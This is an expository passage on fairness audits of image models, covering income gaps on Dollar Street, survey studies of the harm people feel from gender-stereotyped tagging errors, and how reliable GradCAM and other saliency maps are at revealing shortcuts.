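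The largest SigLIP 2 model was 95.7% accurate on GeoDE, whose 40 labels include none of Nwatu's rarer objects, but only 57.2% accurate on Dollar Street. The two tests differ in other ways, but a short list of familiar objects can make a model seem better at recognizing objects from around the world than it is.

*STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how models will cope with unfamiliar data, also uses Dollar Street. The models its method ranks higher gain more points of accuracy on higher-income homes than on lower-income ones, the opposite of the pattern in *DINOv3*. The two results can both be right, since the *STAMP* test used only 1,600 images and compared many kinds of model, but they give little reason to expect the income gap to close by itself.

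Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a more recent regional comparison in *Polytropos*, asking GPT-4.1-mini to name the culture that produced each of 374 museum objects. Its answers matched the museum's record for 80% of the objects from East Asia but only 25% of those from the Americas, and it often labeled American work as European. Some American objects may look European, so the photograph alone may not be enough to identify them. GPT-4.1-mini is also a small, older model, and newer ones may do better.

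### What made the income gap measurable

DeVries and colleagues could measure the income gap because photographers had visited both poor and rich homes, recorded each household's income, and used the same list of objects everywhere. If the photographs had come only from the web, the test would have missed many of the poor homes. Dollar Street still lacks some groups. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) counts 2,141 pictures from low-income African homes but none from low-income European ones. An accuracy gap between Africa and Europe therefore partly reflects income, and nobody can use this collection to compare poor homes on the two continents.

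Using the same labels everywhere also creates errors. Dollar Street files some clay pots under "refrigerator" because families use them to keep food cool. A model that answers "clay pot" is then marked wrong, although it has described the picture correctly. Nwatu and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the original labels with the objects pictured and found an average mismatch of 38.25% across topics. Some of the measured income gap may therefore come from the labels.

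One possible remedy, tested on CLIP and a SigLIP 2 model, is to describe what each object does. Instead of "bed", the search used "object that provides a place to sleep", which also covers a straw mat. Recall is the share of the relevant pictures for each topic that the search found. With these descriptions, the difference in recall between richer and poorer homes shrank by a median of 6 points for CLIP and 11 points for the SigLIP 2 model.

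But overall recall fell, partly because CLIP matched some descriptions to the wrong objects. For example, a search for something that cleans dishes also returned images of dishes. Combining the name and the function improved recall markedly for poorer homes but reduced it slightly for richer ones. The experiment shows that wording accounts for part of the gap, and that changing it can help without retraining the model.

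### Recognition and surveillance

Adding missing group labels can make people easier to single out, the danger Katzman and colleagues see in group tags generally. Object labels can do this too. A "menorah" tag would help a Jewish user search a family album, but it could also help someone with access to many people's albums compile a list of Jewish households.

This is a strong argument against adding group labels to a product, but a weaker one against recording groups in a test set. An auditor can check whether a tagger applies "person" to women in hijabs without building a tagger that outputs "Muslim". The test data still need protection, because anyone who obtains photographs with group labels could train a classifier on them to identify members of the group.

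Yang and colleagues decided not to release their annotations of gender, skin colour and age, for ethical reasons. They planned a web tool that would let researchers rebalance the pictures in a category without receiving the annotations. Withholding them better protects the people pictured, but makes it harder for outsiders to check the annotations or calculate accuracy gaps themselves.

Asking people to take part and describe themselves, as Sony AI did for FHIBE, gives them more control. However, people who have the most to fear from being identified may be the least willing to volunteer, so an auditor would again have too few images of them.

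## Which stereotyped errors people experience as harmful

The metrics described so far count labels but don't measure how people react to wrong ones. *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys and experiments that asked people about their reactions to gender stereotypes in photo search. The paper appeared in June 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

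The studies cover false positives, where a model detects an object that is not in the picture. If a phone wrongly detects an oven in a photograph of a woman, the photograph turns up when the phone's owner searches for "oven". This error reinforces a stereotype because people associate ovens with women, while the same error on a photograph of a man violates the stereotype. Wrongly detecting a bowl is neutral because people don't associate bowls with either gender.

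### Pragmatic and experiential harm

Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm an error might do. A pragmatic harm is a measurable change for the worse in how someone thinks of, feels about or treats the stereotyped group. For example, a user who keeps seeing images of women wrongly tagged "oven" might come to think of women as less competent. An experiential harm is the distress that people report, such as feeling upset or ashamed. Wang and colleagues compare it to the harm of microaggressions, small slights that each look accidental on their own.

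Either harm can occur without the other. A tag may make a woman feel insulted without changing anyone's opinion of women, or worsen a man's opinion of women without distressing anyone. Pragmatic harm is closer to representational harm as Katzman and colleagues define it, because a group's standing depends largely on what other people think of it.

### Which objects people see as stereotyped

For Study 1, Wang and colleagues recruited 80 Americans online, half of them men and half women. They showed each person 20 of the 80 types of object in COCO and asked whether American society associates each one with men or women, regardless of the participant's own beliefs. More than half of those asked reported a gender stereotype for each of 13 objects, including handbags and wine glasses (women) and ties and trucks (men). Nobody reported one for 18 others, including carrots, traffic lights and keyboards.

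*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao and colleagues) used keyboards, computer mice, knives, forks and spoons as examples of gender bias. In the early draft, *Measuring stereotype harm from machine learning errors* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2023), participants did not link any of the five with a gender. But only 20 people judged each object. If 10% of Americans linked keyboards with men, there would still be a 12% chance that none of the 20 would say so.

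The number of stereotypes reported also depends on the questionnaire. When 120 other people judged the 600 objects in Open Images, most raters saw a stereotype in 249 of them, or 42%, compared with 16% in COCO. Wang and colleagues suggest in their 2023 draft that the COCO figure was lower because anyone who reported a stereotype in that survey had the extra work of explaining it, which the Open Images survey did not require.

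For Study 2, one of the researchers sorted those explanations and found that 45% described what people do or own, such as "women are often seen wearing handbags and buying them". 22% mentioned a role, such as cooking for the family, and 11% mentioned a character trait. When participants explained why a stereotype was harmful, 40% said it excludes people from something, for example when others look down on a man who cooks dinner. 26% said it confines people to a role, and 13% said it implies a bad trait.

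Among people who said which gender a stereotype harmed, women named women 79% of the time and men named women 67% of the time. The sample is so small that this difference could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues think that different reasons may call for different remedies. If a stereotype comes from what people see around them, changing a model's output will do little unless society changes too. If it shuts people out of a role, showing more people who defy it might help.

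The answers can also be used to test bias amplification, a measure of how far a model exaggerates links in its data. For each version of the measure, Wang and colleagues took the 249 Open Images objects it ranked as most biased and counted how many were among the 249 stereotypes. Zhao's version found 124 and the directional version found 120, compared with about 103 expected by chance. The two versions correctly identified which gender the stereotype was about in only 57% and 61% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Both did better on COCO, where the directional version got the gender right for all 13 objects. Reducing bias amplification may therefore not reduce stereotypes.

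### The effect of one page of search results

Study 3a tested for pragmatic harm in 600 people. Each person saw a mock page of search results with eight photographs. Five contained the object, and three were errors by a real model. A caption under each photograph stated whether the object was in it.

In one version of the page, the search word was "oven" and the three errors showed women. In another, the errors showed men. The neutral version used the same photographs as the version with women and changed only the search word, to "bowl", which was possible because each of the five correct photographs contained both an oven and a bowl. Any difference in how people responded to these two versions therefore had to come from the word or from chance. Wang and colleagues made a parallel set of pages with hair dryers and toothbrushes.

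The participants then tagged and captioned new pictures. They also estimated whether women or men use ovens more and are more often homemakers, rated women's warmth and competence, and answered questions about their feelings towards women. The last questions measured benevolent sexism, a protective but patronising attitude to women. Wang and colleagues had expected stereotype-reinforcing errors to affect these responses, but found no significant effect on any of them after correcting for the number of comparisons.

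They suspect that such harms build up over years and are too diffuse to appear in one session. That may be true, but a null result after one exposure is not evidence for it. The experiment could also have missed a small immediate effect. About 100 people saw each version of the page for each object, so a difference between two groups would have to be about 0.4 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected. Pooling the two objects would lower that to about 0.28.

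### Image search and beliefs about occupations

Other experiments have found that image search can change beliefs. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) asked people what percentage of workers in various occupations were women. Two weeks later, the same people saw search results with an altered gender balance and answered again. Their original estimates mattered most, but the search results accounted for about 7% of the new ones. If that 7% is treated as a weight, raising the share of women in the results from 10% to 90% would raise the average estimate by 5 to 6 percentage points.

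For *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues had 423 Americans look up 22 occupations on either Google Images or Google News. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people who searched for images then associated the occupations more strongly with one gender. They did so both when moving a slider between "male" and "female" and in an implicit association test, which infers associations from how quickly people sort words. Some of the effect remained three days later. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022), Vlasceanu and Amodio also found that gender-biased search results led people to think and act in ways that reinforce inequality.

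These results are compatible with the null result for ovens. Vlasceanu and Amodio used little-known occupations such as peruker, or wig-maker, about which people have few beliefs to overcome. Guilbeault's participants did 22 searches instead of looking at one page. Kay and colleagues asked for an exact percentage, which can reveal smaller shifts than the coarser sliders in Study 3a can, as the 2023 draft points out.

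Another difference may matter more. Someone who sees a page of mostly male pilots can reasonably treat it as evidence about pilots. Viewers in Study 3a read in the captions that the women's photographs contained no oven, so the page gave them evidence about the software but not about women. Users of a real app can usually see for themselves that an oven is missing, but they often can't see that a woman tagged "nurse" is a doctor. Wrong occupation tags could therefore affect beliefs as Kay's search results did, though Study 3a did not test this.

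### How harmful people rated the errors

In Study 3b, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found different errors, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). The stereotyped objects were ovens and hair dryers for women, and baseball gloves and neckties for men. Wang and colleagues analysed the ratings with a regression, which in its simplest form is

$$\text{rating} = a + b\,x + \text{error},$$

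where $x$ is 1 for a stereotype-reinforcing error and 0 for a neutral one. The coefficient $b$ is then the average difference between the two, in points on the scale. It was 1.06 for women, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.47, and 0.18 for men, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.59. Women thus rated the reinforcing errors about one point worse, and the men's difference could easily be zero.

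One point is a modest difference on a scale from 0 to 9. The coefficient doesn't show how high the ratings were, since a rise from 1 to 2.06 and a rise from 6 to 7.06 both give 1.06. It also doesn't show whether most women rated the errors slightly worse or a few women rated them much worse.

The 2023 draft gives separate results for stereotypes about each gender. Women rated errors that reinforce stereotypes about men, such as a necktie wrongly tagged on a man, 1.05 points worse than neutral errors, almost the same gap as for errors about women. They may have felt that linking neckties with men excludes women from business, or their ratings may partly express disapproval of stereotypes in general rather than personal distress. Participants' ratings of harm to society were extremely close to their ratings of personal harm. Everyone rated all the types of error, so some people may have guessed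 what the study was comparing.

Study 4 used 40 stereotyped and 20 neutral objects from Open Images. Its 300 participants reported whether an error made them upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed. The table, which combines figures from the published paper and the draft, shows how much worse they rated each type of error than a neutral one.

| Participants | Stereotype-reinforcing errors | Stereotype-violating errors |
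|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.67 | +0.42 |
| Men | +0.33 | +0.67 |

Women and men both rated stereotype-reinforcing and stereotype-violating errors as worse than neutral errors, but women minded the reinforcing errors more, while men minded the violating errors more. Averaged over all participants, ratings of the two types differed by only 0.04 points, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have missed the difference between women and men.

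### Lipstick on men and neckties on women

Much of the disagreement came from things people wear. Wang and colleagues classed 13 of the 40 stereotyped objects as wearable, including lipstick, perfume, necklaces and suits. For the other 27, women rated reinforcing errors 0.49 points worse than violating ones, and men rated them about the same (−0.03). For wearable objects, the ratings moved towards violating errors by 0.69 points among women and 0.94 among men. The difference for wearable objects was therefore

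$$0.49 - 0.69 = -0.20 \ \text{(women)}, \qquad -0.03 - 0.94 = -0.97 \ \text{(men)}.$$

Men rated an error like identifying lipstick on a man almost a point worse than the same error on a woman. Women also rated the error on a man as worse, but only slightly.

Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is precarious manhood, the idea that men feel they must keep proving their masculinity, so a feminine tag on a man threatens them. The other is transphobia, here meaning hostility to a mismatch between someone's perceived gender and their clothing.

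Precarious manhood seems incomplete as an explanation. According to figures in the draft, men also rated masculine items such as neckties as more harmful on women than on men, by about 0.78 points, which a threat to manhood doesn't easily explain. A dislike of people crossing gender lines in dress would explain both results. However, only four of the wearable items were masculine, and Wang and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

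### Whose reactions should count

If men's reactions to lipstick do come from precarious manhood or transphobia, Wang and colleagues think developers should give them less weight. They draw on two ideas from philosophy. Standpoint epistemology holds that people in a subordinate position often understand it better than others do. Epistemic injustice is the wrong of giving someone's word too little credit, often because of prejudice. Both ideas are reasons to believe women who say a sexist error hurts them, but they give much less support to a man's complaint about lipstick if it rests on a norm that harms other people.

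One objection is that this replaces measurement with judgement. The studies did not measure anyone's attitude to transgender people or anxiety about masculinity, so the only evidence of prejudice is the ratings it is supposed to explain. Researchers who accept the ratings they expected and explain away the others cannot learn that they were wrong. Some men may also have had better reasons than prejudice for their ratings. A man whose classmates bullied him for seeming feminine might find the lipstick tag a familiar taunt, and discounting men's ratings as a group would discount his too.

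But taking every rating at face value is also a judgement that all discomfort counts equally, whatever its cause. Engelmann and Susser reject that judgement when they dismiss white supremacists' complaints about equality. Low ratings can also mislead. *Representativeness and face-ism* (2022) cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognise gender-biased search results, so averaging the ratings would count their failure to notice bias as an absence of harm. Users' preferences can mislead too, since Kay and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to search results that matched the stereotype of an occupation.

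I don't think anyone can avoid the judgement, but researchers can keep it separate from the data by publishing each group's ratings before applying any weights. They can also test the explanation by checking whether the lipstick effect came mainly from people who scored high on an established measure of transphobia. If it did, the case for discounting it would be much stronger.

The recruitment platform recorded only "male" or "female", so the studies could not represent non-binary people, whose views on mismatched clothing tags would be especially relevant. The studies recruited participants only in the United States, and about three quarters of those who rated errors in Study 4 were white. The studies covered only gender stereotypes, so they cannot show how Black users experience a tag like "gorilla".

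### Weighting errors by reported harm

Any count of errors gives each one a weight, even if nobody chose it. Let $n_e$ be the number of errors of type $e$, such as "oven" on a woman, and $w_e$ the weight of each. The total is

$$H = \sum_e n_e\,w_e.$$

Accuracy gives every error a weight of 1, which is why the three hypothetical models that tagged doctors scored the same. Accuracy can also rise when a model becomes more harmful. If a developer cuts neutral errors from 90 to 60 while stereotype-reinforcing errors rise from 10 to 30, total errors fall from 100 to 90.

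Using the ratings as weights would address this, but the result depends on who does the rating. Suppose one tagger makes 100 stereotype-reinforcing errors and another makes 100 stereotype-violating ones. The extra harm compared with neutral errors is 67 points for the first tagger and 42 for the second using the women's ratings in Study 4, and 33 and 67 using the men's. Averaging the two sets of ratings gives 50 and about 55, so the tagger that reinforces stereotypes scores as slightly less harmful.

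The coefficients alone also can't set the weights, because they measure only how much more harm a reinforcing error does than a neutral one. If women rate a neutral error at 0.5, a reinforcing error rates 1.17 and should count 2.3 times as much. If they rate a neutral error at 3, a reinforcing error should count only 1.2 times as much. Adding ratings also assumes that nine people who each report a 1 together suffer as much as one person who reports a 9, which nothing in the studies supports.

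In their 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues call such weighting a reductive reading of the findings but a good place to start. A simpler remedy would be to require stronger evidence before applying a sensitive tag like "oven" to anyone. Wang and colleagues consider that insufficient because the harm also depends on who gets the tag. But treating women's and men's photographs differently would require the app to guess each person's gender, which brings its own problems.

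Weighting errors directly by the men's ratings would make wrongly tagging men with "lipstick" one of the first errors to fix. The easiest fix is to make the tagger apply "lipstick" to men less often, but it would then miss more of the men who are wearing it. This would spare some users an error they dislike, but it would erase people who already get too little recognition.

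## What attention maps show about the basis of a prediction

A model can give the right label for a bad reason. *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples from a model that captions photographs. The model wrongly called a woman at a laptop a man, and correctly called a tennis player a man. In both cases, a heatmap suggested that the word "man" depended mainly on something other than the person, such as the laptop. The tennis caption counts as correct when accuracy is measured, but the same reliance on the surroundings could produce an error if the player were a woman.

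These heatmaps are known as attention maps or saliency maps. Burns and colleagues made some of them with GradCAM, which is still one of the most widely used methods.

### How GradCAM makes an attention map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps, each of which records how strongly one feature is present in each part of the picture. In VGG-16, an older network that researchers often use for tests, the grids have 14 × 14 cells.

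Suppose an auditor wants to know why a network labelled a photograph "nurse". GradCAM has four steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network, and keep the feature maps $A^k$ and the score $y^c$ for "nurse".
2. For every cell of every feature map, calculate the gradient, which is how fast the score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each feature map. This gives one weight per feature:

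$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}.$$

4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and replace negative totals with zero:

$$L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Software then enlarges this coarse grid and overlays it in colour on the photograph. Because the last step in calculating the grid removes negative totals, the map shows evidence for "nurse" but not against it.

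Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network classified 82% of the test pictures correctly. Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles, and it mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. Men appeared in 78% of the training pictures of doctors, and women appeared in 93% of the training pictures of nurses. The researchers replaced some of the training pictures with pictures of female doctors and male nurses, and the retrained network was 90% accurate on a more balanced test set.

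The retraining supports the explanation the maps suggested. An auditor could also have found the problem by comparing error rates for women and men, or by counting how many of each were in the training pictures. Unlike the maps, both methods require gender labels and an auditor who has already thought to check for gender.

### Captions that depended on laptops and umbrellas

Burns and colleagues measured how often a captioning model relied on something other than the person. They trained it on COCO pictures, about three quarters of which showed men. The model described 34.1% of the women as men, but only 4.2% of the men as women. An ordinary comparison of error rates would reveal this difference but not its cause.

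To investigate the cause, the researchers blocked out one square of each picture at a time and recorded how much the probability of "man" or "woman" fell. The resulting occlusion map takes longer to make than a GradCAM map, but it directly tests the effect of hiding part of the picture. They counted a hit if the strongest point on the map fell inside the outline of a person. The model's hit rate was 42.8%, compared with 21.3% for points chosen at random. Misses fell more often on umbrellas, benches and suitcases when the caption was about a woman, and on trucks, couches and pizzas when it was about a man.

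Training on equal numbers of women and men barely changed the overall error rate, which was 12.85% compared with 12.83%. Burns and colleagues suggest this is because equal totals do not ensure equal numbers of women and men in the pictures of each object. For example, women could still appear in most of the pictures with umbrellas.

The researchers' method, Equalizer, penalises the model during training for favouring either gender when they mask the person in the image, and rewards it for being confident about the correct gender when the person is visible. The share of women it called men fell from 34.1% to 13.0%, partly because it used neutral words such as "person" more often. This also reduced the share of men it called men, from 75.1% to 59.0%.

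The maps changed much less than the errors did. In a short workshop version of the paper, Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018) report that Equalizer cut errors on a balanced test set from 20.3% to 8.1%, while the share of GradCAM maps with their strongest point on a person rose from 40.7% to 48.7%. These figures don't show whether the improved model still relied heavily on the surroundings or the maps are just a rough guide to what it relied on.

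### A score for the overlap between two maps

A single strongest point is a crude summary of a map. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, compare whole maps instead. Their score adapts intersection over union, a standard measure that divides the area two shapes share by the total area they cover. They first divide each map by its total, so that its values add up to one. For two such maps, $\widehat{M}_1$ and $\widehat{M}_2$, the score is

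$$B = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (\widehat{M}_1)_{ij}\,(\widehat{M}_2)_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} \left(\dfrac{(\widehat{M}_1)_{ij}+(\widehat{M}_2)_{ij}}{2}\right)^2}.$$

Identical maps score 1, and maps with no overlap score 0. Take two maps with four cells each, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5, 0.5, 0)$. Only the second cell is above zero in both, so the top of the fraction is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The average of the two maps is $(0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0)$, and its squares add up to 0.375. The score is

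$$\frac{0.25}{0.375} \approx 0.67.$$

Ordinary intersection over union would give 0.33, because the maps share one of the three cells they cover. A score of 0.67 therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of the area overlaps. Zero is also the wrong baseline, because a map that weights all four cells equally gives no information about location but would still score 0.57 against an outline that fills a single cell.

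Serianni and colleagues use the formula to compute two scores. The mask score compares a model's map for a label with the true outline of the relevant thing, such as a bird or a mouth, and averages the result over many pictures. The heatmap score compares the maps for two labels, such as "Wearing Lipstick" and "Male". A high heatmap score means the model uses the same regions for both labels.

For yes-or-no labels, GradCAM usually shows only the evidence for "yes", so they use the gradient of the score's absolute value, $|y^c|$, instead. The map then shows the evidence for whichever answer the model gave.

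### Birds on land and water

Serianni and colleagues first tested the mask score on Waterbirds, an existing dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training pictures, between 50% and 100% of the birds were on a matching background. The background is uninformative at 50% and perfectly predicts the label at 100%. In the test pictures, bird and background were unrelated.

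Worst-group accuracy, here the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background, fell from 0.81 at 50% to 0.21 at 100%. The mask score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Both measures are averaged over 20 networks, and a second type of network showed a similar pattern.

Worst-group accuracy fell by 74% and the mask score by 42%, which contradicts the paper's claim that the fall in the mask score "almost exactly mirrors" the proportional fall in worst-group accuracy. The two did fall together, as expected if the mask score tracks reliance on the background. A developer could use the score to see which of two similar networks relies more on the background, but not to predict how accurate either will be.

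The maps can also help explain low accuracy. Suppose a classifier often mislabels landbirds pictured over water. It might be using the whole background, or one object in it, such as a boat. Or the landbirds over water might mostly be in flight, and so look smaller and be harder to recognise. In that case the classifier is using the bird, and new backgrounds would not help. All three faults could produce the same accuracy but different maps.

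### Lipstick, moustaches and hair

CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, has 40 yes-or-no labels for each face. Serianni and colleagues point out that the criteria for its "Male" label are unclear, so "Male" here means only that the dataset gives a face that label.

Serianni and colleagues calculated mask scores for 17 CelebA labels that correspond to an outlined part of the face or something worn on it. Unlike on Waterbirds, these scores were not strongly related to worst-group accuracy. The researchers see this as a sign that the maps reveal something accuracy misses, but it could also mean that the mask score is a poor measure of bias in real photographs. They knew the shortcut in Waterbirds and could check the maps against it, but nobody has that knowledge for CelebA.

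Next they compared the map for each label with the map for "Male". The table lists five labels and the absolute value of the correlation between the model's predictions for each label and its predictions for "Male".

| Label | Correlation with "Male" (0 to 1) | Heatmap score with "Male" |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing Lipstick | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Mustache | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Blond Hair | 0.34 | 0.72 |
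| Wavy Hair | 0.37 | 0.65 |

Lipstick had the highest heatmap score of any label. Its maps covered the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth, much like those for "Male". The model may therefore have been predicting lipstick partly from whether a face looked like a woman's. If so, it would tend to miss lipstick on men and predict it for women not wearing any. Worst-group accuracy for lipstick was still fairly high.

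Nearly everyone with a moustache is labelled "Male", as are about half of the people without one. The heatmap score was 0.94 for faces not labelled "Male" and 0.82 to 0.84 for faces with that label. Serianni and colleagues conclude that the model ruled out moustaches on women largely from the same cues it used for gender. That shortcut doesn't work for faces labelled "Male", because many of them have no moustache.

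Blond and wavy hair appear in the same part of the image and had similar correlations with "Male", but the attention maps for blond hair put more weight on the eyes than those for wavy hair. One possible reason is that CelebA's labels for wavy hair are inconsistent, which could make the maps less informative.

To find out how much the overlap with "Male" depended on the training labels, Serianni and colleagues retrained the model on equal-sized subsets of the pictures, in which the correlation between the hair label and "Male" varied from −0.5 to −0.1. They used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how consistently the overlap rose and fell with the strength of that correlation. For wavy hair, tau was 0.785, so weakening the correlation reduced the overlap. For blond hair, it was 0.007, so changing the correlation made no consistent difference.

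If the correlation between the labels had caused the overlap for blond hair, weakening it should have reduced the overlap. Serianni and colleagues therefore suspect an unlabelled confounder, meaning something in the pictures linked to both blond hair and gender that nobody recorded. Suppose the blond women in CelebA wear more eye make-up than the other women. The model could learn to use eye make-up as a cue for both blond hair and gender. Removing some of the blond women would weaken the correlation between the labels, but those who remained would still wear more of it than the other women.

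The overlap might also have nothing to do with gender. People with blond hair often have pale eyebrows, so the area around the eyes is good evidence of hair colour. If the model used the colour of the eyebrows for "Blond Hair" and their shape for "Male", the maps would overlap even if the labels were uncorrelated. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and nobody has identified the suspected confounder.

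Identifying the confounder matters for rebalancing, the common remedy of training on more equal numbers from each group. Researchers often use blond hair and gender in CelebA to test methods of reducing bias. If eye make-up is the confounder, a developer could include equal numbers of blond women and blond men and still leave the link between make-up and blond hair in place. The developer would have to label make-up and balance that too. Burns and colleagues had a similar problem with umbrellas, though COCO already had labels for those. Serianni and colleagues say only that rebalancing might work poorly for blond hair. They did not test whether it would raise accuracy for blond men, and it might do so even if the attention maps stayed the same.

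### Different features in the same region

An attention map shows which part of an image a model used to make a prediction, but not what it detected there. The heatmap score for eyeglasses was 0.86, surprisingly high for a label only weakly correlated with "Male". The maps for eyeglasses and "Male" both concentrated on the eyes and eyebrows.

Serianni and colleagues checked whether the model used the same features to predict "Male" as to predict glasses. They trained one set of models to predict "Male" using only pictures of people with glasses, and another using only pictures of people without them. If glasses were the cue for gender, the models trained on people with glasses should still have relied on the eyes. Instead, their attention maps shifted to the mouth, probably because glasses cover the parts of the eyes and eyebrows that help to predict gender. The original model had probably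 used different features for the two predictions, and those features happened to be in the same place.

The high score for lipstick could have a similar cause. People who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too, so the model may have used eye make-up to predict lipstick and the shape of the eyebrows to predict "Male". Eye make-up would still be a spurious cue for lipstick, but it would be a different cue from gender. To remove that cue, a developer would need pictures of people who wear one kind of make-up without the other.

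An attention map would also have been of limited use with Clarifai's pornography filter. It might have shown that the filter relied on people's skin, but it could not have shown whether the cue was skin colour or studio lighting, because both affect the same pixels.

### Sanity checks

Before relying on a map, an auditor needs to know that it depends on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working back. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the answers. Either change should alter the maps, because the resulting network does not use features learned for the task.

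GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which produces sharper maps, failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines the two methods. Their maps hardly changed as the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. A map of a bird can look convincing because it outlines the bird, whatever the network has learned. Selvaraju and colleagues had used Guided GradCAM to analyse their network's mistakes on ImageNet, so that analysis is less reliable than it seemed.

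A method that passes these sanity checks can still highlight the wrong region. Whether a method passes also depends on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests with pictures that each contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passed these tests, which suggests that the original checks are not a good way to rank methods.

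### Finding a shortcut that researchers planted

A stronger test is to train a network to use a known shortcut and see whether the maps reveal it. In *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021) took pictures of cats and dogs, added a ball to every cat picture, and trained two kinds of network on the result. Accuracy was at least 97% on similar pictures but only 74% and 80% on pictures without balls, so the networks had learned to use the ball.

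GradCAM and three other methods all detected the shift in weight from the cat to the ball. In maps for cat pictures, the cat had 70% to 90% of the weight in networks trained without the balls and 20% to 50% in networks that used the ball. The ball's share rose from 10% or less to between 30% and 80%.

The maps for dogs were misleading. They mostly highlighted the dog, but scrambling the highlighted pixels affected the predictions little more than scrambling random ones. The networks had probably learned to predict "dog" whenever there was no ball, and a map can't highlight a missing ball. A classifier could stereotype people in the same way. If it labelled people "nurse" unless it detected short hair, its maps for female doctors might still highlight something that looked reasonable.

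*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a stricter test. The researchers randomly gave photographs of similar bird species one of two labels, then altered part of every picture that had one of those labels, for example by adding a watermark. Since nothing else predicted the label, a network with over 95% accuracy must have relied almost entirely on the altered area, and its maps should have put nearly all their weight there. None of the five methods tested, including GradCAM, consistently produced such maps. The best was SHAP, which estimates how much each part of a picture contributes to the prediction. On average, it put 69% of the weight on the altered area, which covered 40% of the picture. The methods also tended to detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

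*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) found that GradCAM and plain gradients were the least likely of the methods it tested to highlight things the network was not using.

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what to look for, but an auditor often does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to use a hospital's tag on X-rays, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They tested four kinds of heatmap, though not GradCAM. The maps revealed the tag and the stripes if the researchers chose pictures that contained them, but did not reveal the blur. They also highlighted the tag when a network was not using it, so an auditor could mistake a harmless detail for the basis of a prediction.

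Adebayo and Muelly's team then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One version of the classifier used a planted shortcut. People who saw heatmaps for this version gave it a median of 3, whether or not they had been told about possible shortcuts. People who saw only its predictions gave it a median of 4. The heatmaps may have made people somewhat more cautious, but they did not lead them to reject the faulty model. Only explanations that measured how much the classifier depended on concepts the researchers had chosen in advance did so, and only for people who knew about the possible shortcuts.

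The maps may contain information that people cannot see. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained a second model to classify heatmaps by whether they came from a network that used a shortcut. For networks that classified simple shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But it was trained on heatmaps from 70 networks that used the same planted shortcut and 70 that did not, and an auditor who doesn't know what the shortcut is could not assemble such a collection.

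### Blank maps and hidden regions

More recent work has found faults in GradCAM. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) describes a network that had no access to part of each picture, yet GradCAM still highlighted some of that part. The cause is the averaging of gradients in the third step. Suppose a feature has values $(2, 2, 0, 0)$ in four cells, but only the first cell affects the score, so the gradients are $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. The average gradient is 0.25, and the map is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$. The second cell looks as important as the first, although a small change to it would not affect the score.

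The same paper mentions an experiment in which researchers retrained a model to make its GradCAM maps unreliable. An auditor who relied on GradCAM maps of a company's model would therefore have to trust that the company had not done the same.

GradCAM can also miss the evidence. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), a classifier was used to detect defects on wafers, the thin discs used to make computer chips. For one defect in the centre of a wafer, the GradCAM map was almost blank, while an occlusion map located the defect. The paper also warns against comparing maps across different kinds of network. GradCAM weights activations by their gradients, while attention rollout, a method for transformers, multiplies the attention weights from successive layers. This difference in method can make two maps differ even if the networks rely on the same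 evidence.

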